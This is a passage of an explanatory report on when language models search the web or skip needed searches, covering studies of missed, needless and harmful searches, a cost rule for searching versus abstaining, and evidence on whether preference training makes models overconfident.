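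*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that a strongly worded rule against unneeded tool calls also discouraged needed ones. Instructions unrelated to tools can also affect how often a model uses them. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the rate at which Qwen2.5 72B used a tool on graph problems varied by 99 percentage points between wordings of the prompt. The variation disappeared when the same closing sentence replaced each wording's own instructions on how to format the answer.

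Some models search more than others even with the same instructions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models. o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and on 169 with those of o4-mini. A developer who wants more searches therefore can't rely on rewriting the instructions.

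### Noticing a gap without acting on it

Mistral's 90 abstentions probably came from detecting questions it couldn't answer rather than from a general tendency to abstain. In the run without a search tool, it abstained on 43% of the news questions but on no more than 0.5% of the common-knowledge ones.

Giving Mistral the search tool made almost no difference. It still abstained on 47% of the news questions, and its accuracy rose only from 39% to 42%. With the tool, GPT-5 mini's abstentions fell from 50% to 14%, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 83%. The instruction allowed Mistral to look up obscure facts it did not know, and most of the questions it abstained on were about such facts.

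*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in four small open models. The researchers asked each model 817 factual questions ten times without a search tool, and counted a search as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once. When the models had a search tool, they did not use it on 57% to 74% of the questions where a search was necessary.

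The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed a search. In most of the bad decisions by the two models they traced in detail, the classifier correctly predicted whether a search was needed but the model did the opposite, so the models contained information about their own limits that they did not use well.

Cheng and colleagues also had the classifier, instead of the model, decide whether to search. On new questions, this cut the share of bad decisions, including needless searches, from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because never searching would have been wrong on only about 26% of the questions for Qwen and 28% for Llama.

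A classifier's success also doesn't prove that a model recognises its own ignorance in any stronger sense, since the classifier may be detecting signs that a question is hard. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by asking models whether they needed help and comparing their replies with what they did. If a model's doubts are sound but don't lead to searches, better calibration won't fix the problem. The developer has to connect the two, for example by running a search automatically whenever the model is about to abstain. For Mistral, that rule would have triggered a search on all 90 questions where it abstained, but on none of the 20 it answered falsely.

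## Comparing each decision with what searching would have done

A log of a model's searches doesn't show what the skipped ones would have found. Wu and colleagues could work this out because they tested each question with no search, with a forced search, and with the choice left to the model. Comparing the answers from the first two conditions shows how much searching helped on each question, and the third shows whether the model chose to search.

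Their main test used 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations, such as "National Guards", "Damodaran" and "CDA01" (a part number for a sensor that measures electric current). Only 262 have a Wikipedia page. For each of the 500, the researchers asked seven models, "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [name or term]?" When they forced a search, the prompt included up to five Google results, each with a title, short extract and link. When the models could choose whether to search, the researchers told them to do so only if they genuinely needed outside information.

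GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked each one against the web. The paragraph's score is the share of claims it judged correct. A score of 0.70 means that 70% of the claims in an average paragraph were judged correct, not that 70% of the paragraphs were. A refusal contains no claims and scores zero, the same as a paragraph whose claims are all false.

### Need and utility

Wu and colleagues define four quantities for each question:

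- **True need:** the model needs help if its score from memory is below a threshold. In this test the threshold was about 0.9.
- **True utility:** a search has positive utility if the forced-search answer scores higher than the answer from memory, and negative utility if it scores lower.
- **Perceived need:** whether the model says it needs help, when asked without the search tool.
- **Perceived utility:** whether the model searches when it is free to choose. The researchers treat a search as a sign that the model expects it to help.

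In these terms, a missed search has positive true utility but no perceived utility. Some invented scores show how the comparison sorts the possible cases:

| Score from memory | Score with forced search | Model's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | No search | Missed search |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | No search | The model needed help, but searching would not have provided it |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Search | Needless search |
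| 1.0 | 0.6 | Search | Harmful search |

The score from memory also limits how much searching can raise or lower it. A model that scores 0.9 from memory can gain at most 0.1 by searching but lose up to 0.9.

### Results for the 500 entities

The ideal in this table makes the better choice for every entity. The "random" column, calculated from the other figures, gives the score a model would get if it made the same number of searches but picked the entities at random. Percentages are the share of entities searched.

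| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice | Random choice at the same rate | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |
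| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched, so it missed all of the roughly 255 searches that would have raised its score. Since refusals score zero, its score of 0.70 means it refused at most 30% of the time, less often than Mistral Small did on the news questions. The lack of searches may depend on details of the set-up, because in an earlier version of the paper Mistral searched for 172 entities and scored 0.79.

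GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose when to search much better than a random policy would, but it searched too little. Ideal decisions would have included about 150 more searches than the model made, so it skipped at least that many searches it should have made. It would have scored higher by searching every time.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, searched almost as often as the ideal, so the minimum number of helpful searches it missed is only about 35. But its searches didn't improve its average score, and it did no better than choosing at random. It probably missed far more than 35 helpful searches and made a similar number of unhelpful ones. A search rate close to the ideal is therefore weak evidence that a model searches when it would help.

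The other four models searched at least as often as the ideal, so their totals don't prove that they missed any searches. Llama missed none, because it searched for everything.

The paper's appendix gives exact counts for GPT-OSS with a different search engine, Perplexity's. These use a stricter definition, in which a search helps only if it moves the score up from one of three bands (low, middle and high) to another:

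| | GPT-OSS searched | GPT-OSS did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Search would help | 79 | 94 |
| Search would not help | 65 | 262 |

GPT-OSS didn't search in 94 of the 173 cases (54%) where searching would have helped. It still searched more than twice as often when searching would help (46%) as when it wouldn't (20%). Its overall scores hardly changed between Google, Perplexity and two other search engines, so the quality of one engine doesn't explain the result.

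Models skip other tools too. When Wu and colleagues gave Mistral a calculator and asked it to square very large numbers, it skipped the calculator on 305 of the 656 problems where using it would have corrected the answer. Its accuracy on these problems without the calculator was about zero.

### The ideal has the benefit of hindsight

To match the ideal, a model would have to predict correctly what each search would return. Chance also raises the ideal's score. Suppose searching makes no difference, and every paragraph scores either 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability. Always searching and never searching would both average 0.90, but picking the better paragraph for each entity would average 0.95. Searching would also appear to help on a quarter of the entities.

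Part of GPT-5.5's shortfall is probably due to chance, since forced search raised its average by only 0.01 while the ideal raised it by 0.09. Writing each paragraph from memory twice and taking the better score would show how much.

The grading also adds some noise. GPT-4o was instructed to mark uncertain claims as incorrect, so a true claim about an obscure subject could be graded false because there is little about it online. Three people reviewed the grades for 100 responses and agreed with 92% to 99.9% of them. Wu and colleagues consider this only a limited check, because the reviewers accepted nearly every grade and seldom rejected the same ones.

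### When a forced search does harm

Answering from memory, GPT-OSS scored in the top band for 150 entities and in lower bands for 350. Forcing it to search moved 48 of the 150 (32%) to a lower band and 44% of the 350 to a higher one.

One of the harmful searches was for "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS described the colour and scored 1. The search results were all about football clubs, so it wrote about Coventry City, whose nickname is the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey, and scored 0.58. At least two of its errors did not come from the results. GPT-OSS reversed the old and new names of Coventry's stadium, and gave 1898 instead of 1919 as the year the club joined the Football League. The search had moved it to a subject it recalled less accurately, and it filled in the gaps from memory.

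The score doesn't show whether the change of subject was a mistake. If the person in the original conversation meant the football club, the second paragraph was more useful despite its errors.

The 32% also overstates the harm somewhat. It covers only entities on which GPT-OSS had already done very well, and some of those high scores were partly luck, so a second attempt would have scored lower on some entities even without a search. These models also had only a few short extracts and couldn't make follow-up searches, as current products can.

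Forced search did more damage on some other kinds of question. Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison on 500 questions that people had asked ChatGPT, such as how Walmart matches its employees' retirement contributions, and on 314 short factual questions. For the short questions, the scores are shares of correct answers:

| Questions | Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice | Ideal |
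|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.66 (36%) |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Short factual questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 (100%) | 0.79 (41%) |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |

On the users' questions, GPT-OSS did better when it chose whether to search than when it always or never searched. This is the study's best evidence that letting a model choose can help, even when its choices are far from ideal.

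GPT-5.5's drop from 0.65 to 0.57 on the short questions is less convincing evidence of harm, because the answer key was out of date. It lists Warren Buffett as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, a post he left at the end of 2025, several months before GPT-5.5 came out. A search that found his successor would have changed an answer marked correct into one marked wrong, so the comparison would have counted not searching as the ideal choice.

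How often models searched also depended heavily on the type of question. GPT-OSS searched for 30% of the entities but on all of the short questions, while Mistral never searched for the entities but did so on about 80% of the short questions. GPT-OSS needed help with 70% of the entities, so a lack of need can't explain why it searched for so few. Asking a model to "tell me what you know" may encourage it to answer from memory, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

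### Misjudging knowledge and failing to act

Comparing a model's perceived need for a search with its true need detects cases where it skips the search because it wrongly judges that it can answer without one. Comparing perceived need with the model's choice detects cases where it judges that it needs a search but answers anyway.

Wu and colleagues found the first fault in GPT-5.5, which misjudged its need for help, both requesting help unnecessarily and declining help it needed. It also did not always act on its judgments, and sometimes searched after indicating that it needed no help.

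GPT-OSS mainly had the second fault, judging its need well but using searches poorly. The researchers also report that its searches largely matched its stated need. Both findings can be true if GPT-OSS rarely searched without first saying it needed help, but often said so and did not search. That would fit the totals, since it needed help with about 350 entities and searched for about 150.

Llama's decisions about whether to search had little connection with its stated need to search. This caused no missed searches on the entities, because Llama searched every time.

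Running a search whenever the model says it needs help would therefore suit GPT-OSS, but it would carry GPT-5.5's misjudgments straight into its searches.

This diagnosis depends on how the researchers worded the prompt. They tried three versions: an instruction to state whether the model needed a tool, "Do you need help to answer the question?" and "Do you know the answer to the question?" Small changes in wording noticeably altered what the models said, so a model that appears to misjudge its knowledge under one version may do better under another. The third version also suits the task poorly, because a request to describe the National Guards has no single answer to know.

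Even a model that searched exactly when it needed help would fall short of the ideal. If GPT-OSS had searched for all 350 entities it needed help with, fewer than half of those searches would have moved it up a band. Wu and colleagues trained predictors on the models' internal states. These predicted need more accurately than most models' own reports did, but similar predictors of whether a search would help were less reliable. Need depends only on the model and the question, while whether a search helps also depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it.

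### Choosing under a budget

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would save a limited number of searches for the entities where searching would help most. They gave each model an imaginary $10,000, a price per search, and a running count of questions answered and searches made. At $25 a search, for example, the model could afford 400 searches for the 500 entities.

Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. None controlled how much it searched when the prompt left it to work out how many searches remained. The models also chose entities poorly, and their choices got worse as the budget grew.

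The models clearly failed by exceeding the search budget, but comparing their choice of entities with the ideal is unfair. The ideal strategy could rank all 500 entities before searching, while the models saw them one at a time and the researchers counted only the first searches that fitted the budget. A model could search only where it helped and still score badly because the entities where searching helped most came late in the list. A budget also treats every gain in score as equally important, although some false answers do far more harm than others.

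### Using the comparison to train a model

Kim turned the comparison between memory and forced search into a way of training models. Each question gets one of three labels:

- **No search,** if the model succeeds from memory.
- **Search,** if it succeeds only with a search.
- **Unsolved,** if it fails both ways.

Kim trained two small models, Gemma E2B and Qwen3.5-4B, on examples of the right decision, then used preference optimization to train them to favour the better of two responses. The labels, not people's opinions, determined which decision was better.

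The results use a measure called macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It scores the decisions to search and not to search separately, then averages the two scores. Each score combines the fraction of times the model was right to make that decision with the fraction of questions calling for that decision on which the model made it. A model that always makes the same decision therefore scores poorly. If half the questions needed a search, always searching would score only 0.33. Kim's training raised Gemma's score from 0.71 to 0.82 and Qwen's from 0.71 to 0.84.

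Gemma mainly learned not to search when it didn't need to, while Qwen also skipped fewer searches that it needed. The same method could correct both problems because the labels were based on what each model could answer without searching. A general instruction to search more might have helped Qwen, but it would have made Gemma's main problem worse. In his slides, Kim also attributes the gains to better individual decisions, not just to a change in how often the models searched.

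These scores measure the decision to search, not the accuracy of the final answers. They also leave out the unsolved questions, on which a model can still give misleading answers. Kim attributes the failures on these questions to causes including the model's limited ability, too few searches and poor use of the search results.

Sometimes the right decision is to ask a clarifying question instead of searching or answering. In an example from Kim's slides, someone asks for the capital of Georgia. Without search, the model asks whether they mean the country or the US state, but with search it finds one interpretation and answers too soon. The question is labeled "no search", even though the model can't know from memory which place the person means. Training that rewarded only direct answers would have discouraged the model from asking.

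Labels can also go out of date. If a model correctly remembers who runs a company when a developer creates the labels, the method trains it to keep answering that question from memory, even after the company replaces its chief executive. The developer could prevent this by using the label "search" for every question about a fact that can change.

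## What a wrong answer costs against what a search costs

An accuracy score treats every mistake as equally bad, but naming the wrong film director does less harm than giving the wrong dose of a medicine. A simple rule from decision theory takes the harm into account. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the model's answer from memory is right
- *q*, the chance that its answer is right after a search
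- *L*, the loss from a false answer
- *c*, the cost of a search

Suppose for now that the model always gives an answer. If it answers from memory, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it searches first, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. Searching is better when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*

A search is therefore worth making when the loss from a false answer exceeds the break-even loss, *c*/(*q* − *p*). If searching doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, it isn't worth doing, however small *c* is.

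### Overestimating memory

A model has to estimate *p* and may overestimate it. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being right from memory and a 90% chance after searching, a false answer costs $1, and a search costs 1 cent. Searching would cut the expected loss from errors by 40 cents. But if the model estimates that its memory is also 90% reliable, searching appears to have no benefit, so the model skips it, at an average net cost of 39 cents.

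Suppose the model makes the opposite mistake and searches for something it already knows. If the search confirms the answer, the mistake costs 1 cent. At these prices, one bad skip costs as much as 39 needless searches. Model B, the invented model that searched on most questions, made 340 needless searches, which would cost $3.40 in total, less than a single false answer that costs its user $5.

Overconfidence does harm only when it changes whether the model searches. In this example, the model skips the search only if it puts its chance of being right above 89%, so a model that wrongly believed it was 80% reliable would still search. If a false answer cost $10, the threshold would be 89.9%. Changed facts are dangerous because a model may be 95% sure of an outdated name, and it would then skip the search at either threshold.

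### Two examples at one cent a search

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list for developers, gives the same price as Anthropic's, which works out at 1 cent per search. At that price, the break-even loss varies enormously with the type of question:

| | From memory | After searching | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, changed facts | 23.3% correct | 93.5% correct | 1.4 cents |
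| GPT-5.5, descriptions of people and things | score of 0.85 | score of 0.86 | about $1 |

The first row comes from a test by Walters and colleagues on 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as footballers' clubs and companies' quarterly revenues. Almost any error costs more than 1.4 cents, so Luna should nearly always search when asked about such facts.

The two percentages have different denominators because they leave out abstentions. Luna got 24 of 103 answers right from memory and 188 of 201 right with search, so it gave 79 false answers from memory and 13 with search. If it faced all 225 facts both times, searching once per fact would have cost $2.25 and prevented 66 false answers, at 3.4 cents each. Luna averaged 1.58 searches per question across the whole test, which raises the cost to about 5.4 cents per false answer prevented.

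The second row comes from Wu and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without a forced search. Their score is the share of correct claims in a paragraph, so the break-even loss of one dollar applies to a paragraph that is entirely false. In a paragraph with ten claims, each false claim would have to cost about 10 cents for the search to break even. The estimate is rough because the scores are rounded. The true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.02, so the break-even loss is 50 cents or more.

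Questions differ widely around that average. If GPT-5.5 had searched only where it helped, it would have searched on 39% of the questions and scored 0.94, with a break-even loss of about 4 cents. No model can choose that well in advance, but searching can still be worthwhile on particular questions even when it has little value on average.

One cent also covers only the search fee. OpenAI bills the retrieved text as input to the model, measured in tokens (words and fragments of words). For two older models, it charges for a flat 8,000 tokens per search. That much text would cost 6.4 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, at the standard price of $8 per million tokens, and 1.6 cents with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A search with Astra would then cost about 7.4 cents in total, and both break-even losses would be about seven times as high.

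### Abstention as a third choice

A model can also abstain, which has a cost of its own because the user leaves without an answer. Suppose that abstaining costs 20 cents, a false answer $1 and a search 1 cent, and that the model is right 90% of the time after searching. These are the expected losses:

| Chance of being right from memory | Answer from memory | Abstain | Search, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
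| 95% | 5 cents | 20 cents | 11 cents |
| 85% | 15 cents | 20 cents | 11 cents |
| 50% | 50 cents | 20 cents | 11 cents |

When its chance of being right is below 80%, the model should search if it has a search tool and abstain if it doesn't. But if searching led to the right answer only 70% of the time, searching and then always answering would cost 31 cents, and abstaining would be better.

A model can also search first and abstain if the results don't answer the question. GPT-5 mini did this on Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions. Of the 183 it searched, it answered 154 correctly and five incorrectly, and abstained on 24. At the prices above, the expected loss is about 6.4 cents, roughly a third of the cost of abstaining immediately. Abstaining without a search makes sense mainly when a search is unlikely to find anything, as with questions about the distant future.

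### The case against always searching

A needless search costs more than its one-cent fee because the user has to wait for it. If a search takes five seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the wait costs about 4 cents. The fees also add up if a chatbot searches on every question. A service that handled a billion questions a day would pay $10 million a day at list price to search once on each.

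Searching can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Kale's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on fixed facts show how often this happens:

- Of the 438 questions that Haiku got wrong from memory and then searched, it corrected 295 (67%).
- Of the 243 that it got right from memory and then searched, it got 33 wrong (14%).

Haiku's 738 searches cost $7.38 and produced a net gain of 262 correct answers, at 2.8 cents each. But searching also spoiled 33 correct answers, which makes a needless search much more expensive than its fee. If a false answer costs $1, a search on a question that Haiku already had right costs 1 cent plus a 14% chance of losing $1, or about 15 cents. Skipping a search on a question it had wrong costs about 66 cents, or four to five times as much.

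This changes the rule for expensive errors. Let *r* be the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. Then:

*q* − *p* = (1 − *p*)*r* − *p* *s*

With Haiku's rates, this is negative whenever *p* is above about 83%. If those rates held for every question, searching when Haiku was 90% likely to be right would make its answers less accurate, and higher stakes would strengthen the case against searching. But the rates probably vary with the question, and some of the 33 answers may have been correct but worded in a way that the exact-match grader rejected.

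### Questions that have no answer

Searching can also lead a model to answer a question that has no answer. In the over-searching study by Xie and colleagues, access to search raised nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions by 13.3 percentage points but lowered their rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 7.0 points. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, and ignoring search fees, search does more good than harm as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable.

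One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the harm. With search, its rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by about 12.6 points.

Xie and colleagues trace the harm to what searches return. People write much more about what is known than about what is not, so only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. The six models in this part of the study abstained at least 89% of the time when a search returned only documents indicating that there was no answer, but at most 20% of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support one.

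Developers can reduce this harm without giving up search. Adding examples of good abstentions to the instructions raised the six models' rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. It also reduced the computation used per correct response by about a fifth.

The unnecessary searches in the study cost little. On questions they handled correctly, the models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%. At 1 cent a search, that adds about a quarter of a cent per question. Long chains of searches are a bigger problem. When the researchers raised o4-mini's limit from three searches to 19, the computing cost per correct response nearly doubled and overall accuracy fell slightly.

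### Searching without reading

A search also isn't worth running if the model doesn't use what it finds. In Walters and colleagues' test, Luna searched for every prompt when it used OpenAI's own search, but it answered 53.6% of them without opening a page. For those, it relied on snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each title.

The researchers then gave Luna and six set-ups of open models the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. Among the open models, the gap was much wider for sports, where the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. For about 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet still contained the player's old club.

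The comparison doesn't prove that opening a page prevents errors, because some of the weaker models also opened the fewest pages. A smaller experiment is better evidence. The researchers asked three models to check 50 outdated claims that named an athlete's former club. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the page was already in its prompt. GPT-OSS-20B's errors fell from 11 to one, but Qwen3-8B still made eight, down from 16.

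To see why, the researchers tracked how strongly three models favoured the old and new clubs at each stage of processing. In the failures, adding the current page still raised the new club's score, but it lowered the old club's score much less than in the successes, or not at all, so the models answered with the old club. The prompts stated the old club as a fact, so the analysis may exaggerate how much the models stick to the old club when asked an ordinary question.

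The cost rule also applies to opening a page. The open models read pages in sections of up to 40,000 characters, very roughly 10,000 tokens, which would cost about 2 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's price. If reading a page does cut the rate of outdated answers from 6.4% to 1.3%, it is worth the 2 cents when an outdated answer costs more than about 40 cents.

### Who pays

The rule assumes that whoever pays for the search also bears the loss from a false answer. With a consumer chatbot, the company pays for each search, while the user bears most of the loss. A false answer can also harm other people. If Abe Gurko had trusted ChatGPT about New York's mayor, his readers would have been misinformed too.

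Suppose the company bears only a fraction *k* of the loss, through cancelled subscriptions, complaints or damage to its reputation. If it considered only its own costs, it would search when (*q* − *p*)*kL* > *c*. With Luna's figures and *k* at 1%, the company would gain from searching only if a false answer cost the user more than $1.42, but the user would want a search for any loss above 1.4 cents. When the loss is between those two amounts, the company saves money by skipping a search that would be worth its price to the user.

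This incentive doesn't show that any company limits searches to save money. Competition pushes the other way, since a chatbot known for wrong answers will lose customers. The incentive also reverses when a company sells searches to developers. Willison (2025), in *Introducing web search on the Anthropic API*, noted that Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches, while Brave, the search engine it presumably used, charged between $3 and $9. If Anthropic did use Brave, it may have made a small profit on each search, and a search in a free chatbot may cost the company less than a cent.

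Even a company that wanted to minimise its users' losses would have to guess how large they were. A question about who runs a business might come from someone doing a quiz or someone addressing a legal notice. Xie and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every use, because casual conversation favours quick replies while medical diagnosis can justify longer searches.

Users can reduce the harm from wrong answers by checking them, but many don't. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), 29.9% of users said they regularly checked chatbots' answers, 34.6% sometimes did, and 35.5% rarely or never did. Yet 89.5% said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. F-Secure sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about this, but people are also more likely to overstate how often they check than to understate it.

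Links don't help much if people don't follow them. In a UK survey, a quarter of ChatGPT users said they followed its links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for a publishers' trade body, whose members lose visitors when people don't click. An answer from memory usually has no links, so checking it means starting a new search.

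People seem to check less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations where Claude produced output such as a document or code. The analysis covered nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, according to The Decoder. It could not detect checks made outside the conversation, such as in another browser tab.

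Relying on users to check answers is also expensive. If someone's time is worth $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents, which is 50 times the fee for having the model search.

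## Whether preference training makes models skip more searches

Like ordinary users, the people who rate chatbots' answers for developers need time to check a fact, and a false answer can look as good to them as a true one. Developers use their ratings for preference training, which steers a model towards the kinds of answers that people rate higher. In the usual version, raters choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

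One argument blames this process for skipped searches:

1. Raters prefer answers that sound confident.
2. Reward models learn this preference.
3. Models trained this way become more confident than their accuracy warrants.
4. A model that is too confident in its memory searches less.

The second step has the best support. The first holds only in a weaker form, the results on the third are mixed, and the fourth is an inference.

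### Raters dislike doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public collections of paired answers for phrases that express certainty ("I'm certain it's") or doubt ("perhaps it's"). One is labelled synthetic, so its choices between answers may not all come from people.

| | Answers that raters chose | Answers that raters rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
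| Contain an expression of doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Both kinds of phrase were slightly more common in the rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than answers that stressed certainty. They chose answers that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those that stressed certainty.

That dislike may have been partly justified, because a rater who marked down doubtful answers would often have been marking down wrong ones. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chatbots to show how sure they were of their answers to multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt.

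Raters need only prefer plain answers for the argument to hold, because people treat a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time, both when it began with "I'm certain it's" and when it made a plain statement. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that raters might also miss errors because people may be more likely to believe a statement presented confidently as fact.

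### Reward models dislike it more clearly

Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" with replies that contained only an opening phrase, so that differences in score came from the wording. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added confidence scores to pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test of reward models. They compared two copies of each answer, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for the worse answers, where a good reward model would prefer the low score. When the researchers gave the worse answer in a pair a high score and the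 better one a low score, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

According to Leng and colleagues, the datasets used to train reward models generally contain no requests for a confidence score, so the models probably did not learn this preference by copying raters who had compared such scores. It must have come from something else in the data, perhaps a general association between low numbers and poor work.

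The bias persists in newer tests. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested gave direct wrong answers higher scores than wrong answers that expressed uncertainty, even though the uncertain ones are less misleading. When the right answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction based on the models' internal activity reduced the bias in all of them.

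### Confidence before and after preference training

The best-known evidence for the third step is OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which examined how preference training affected the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it to support the claim that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training makes their calibration worse even when it makes them more accurate.

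Preference training also seems to make models sound more certain. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from different stages of training. The versions without preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the versions with it did the opposite.

Leng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving preference training to two small models that had learned by imitating good answers. They tested each model before and after this training on six sets of questions, sometimes asking for a direct answer and sometimes for reasoning first. The results were mixed, although the researchers conclude that preference training made calibration worse. For Llama 3 8B, the calibration error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it rose on five of the six sets when the model answered directly, but never by more than 0.02.

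Llama's results on grade-school maths problems with reasoning help to explain this:

| Llama 3 8B | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 73.9% |
| Calibration error | 0.437 | 0.257 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 51% | 52% |

If Llama had always reported 100% confidence, its calibration error would have been 0.452 before preference training and 0.261 after, almost the same as its actual errors. Its confidence was therefore close to 100% on nearly everything both before and after training, and its calibration improved only because it got more answers right. Even before training, its confidence was useless for deciding when to search.

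One attempt to make a model overconfident had little effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and gave it a bonus for using words that express certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 without this training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). However, the training was short, and Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to each option, so the model may have learned to sound more certain without those probabilities changing much.

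Current commercial models also vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence (64%) almost equalled its accuracy (63%), and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% accuracy and 67% confidence. Three exam answers on one topic are weak evidence of how these models behave in general. But all six have probably had some form of preference training, so it does not seem to make every model overconfident on every task.

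### Training on checkable answers

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding problems. This training uses many of the same algorithms as preference training but doesn't use raters' preferences. It can still make models overconfident.

To see why, suppose that 60% of the training examples for an ambiguous question give answer A and 40% give answer B. A model that learns by imitation does best by giving A a probability of 60%. Now suppose that the model instead earns one point whenever its answer matches the example. If it chooses A with probability *x*, its expected reward is:

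0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*

This is highest when *x* is 1, so the reward pushes the model towards always choosing A, and its probabilities no longer reflect that B was nearly as common. In practice, developers limit how much each round of training can change a model, so it may still choose B sometimes.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that imitation produces good calibration while reward-based training and DPO produce overconfidence. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same material, which included practice at judging its own answers. GRPO, in the table below, is a widely used form of reward-based training. The results are averages over seven tests:

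| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |

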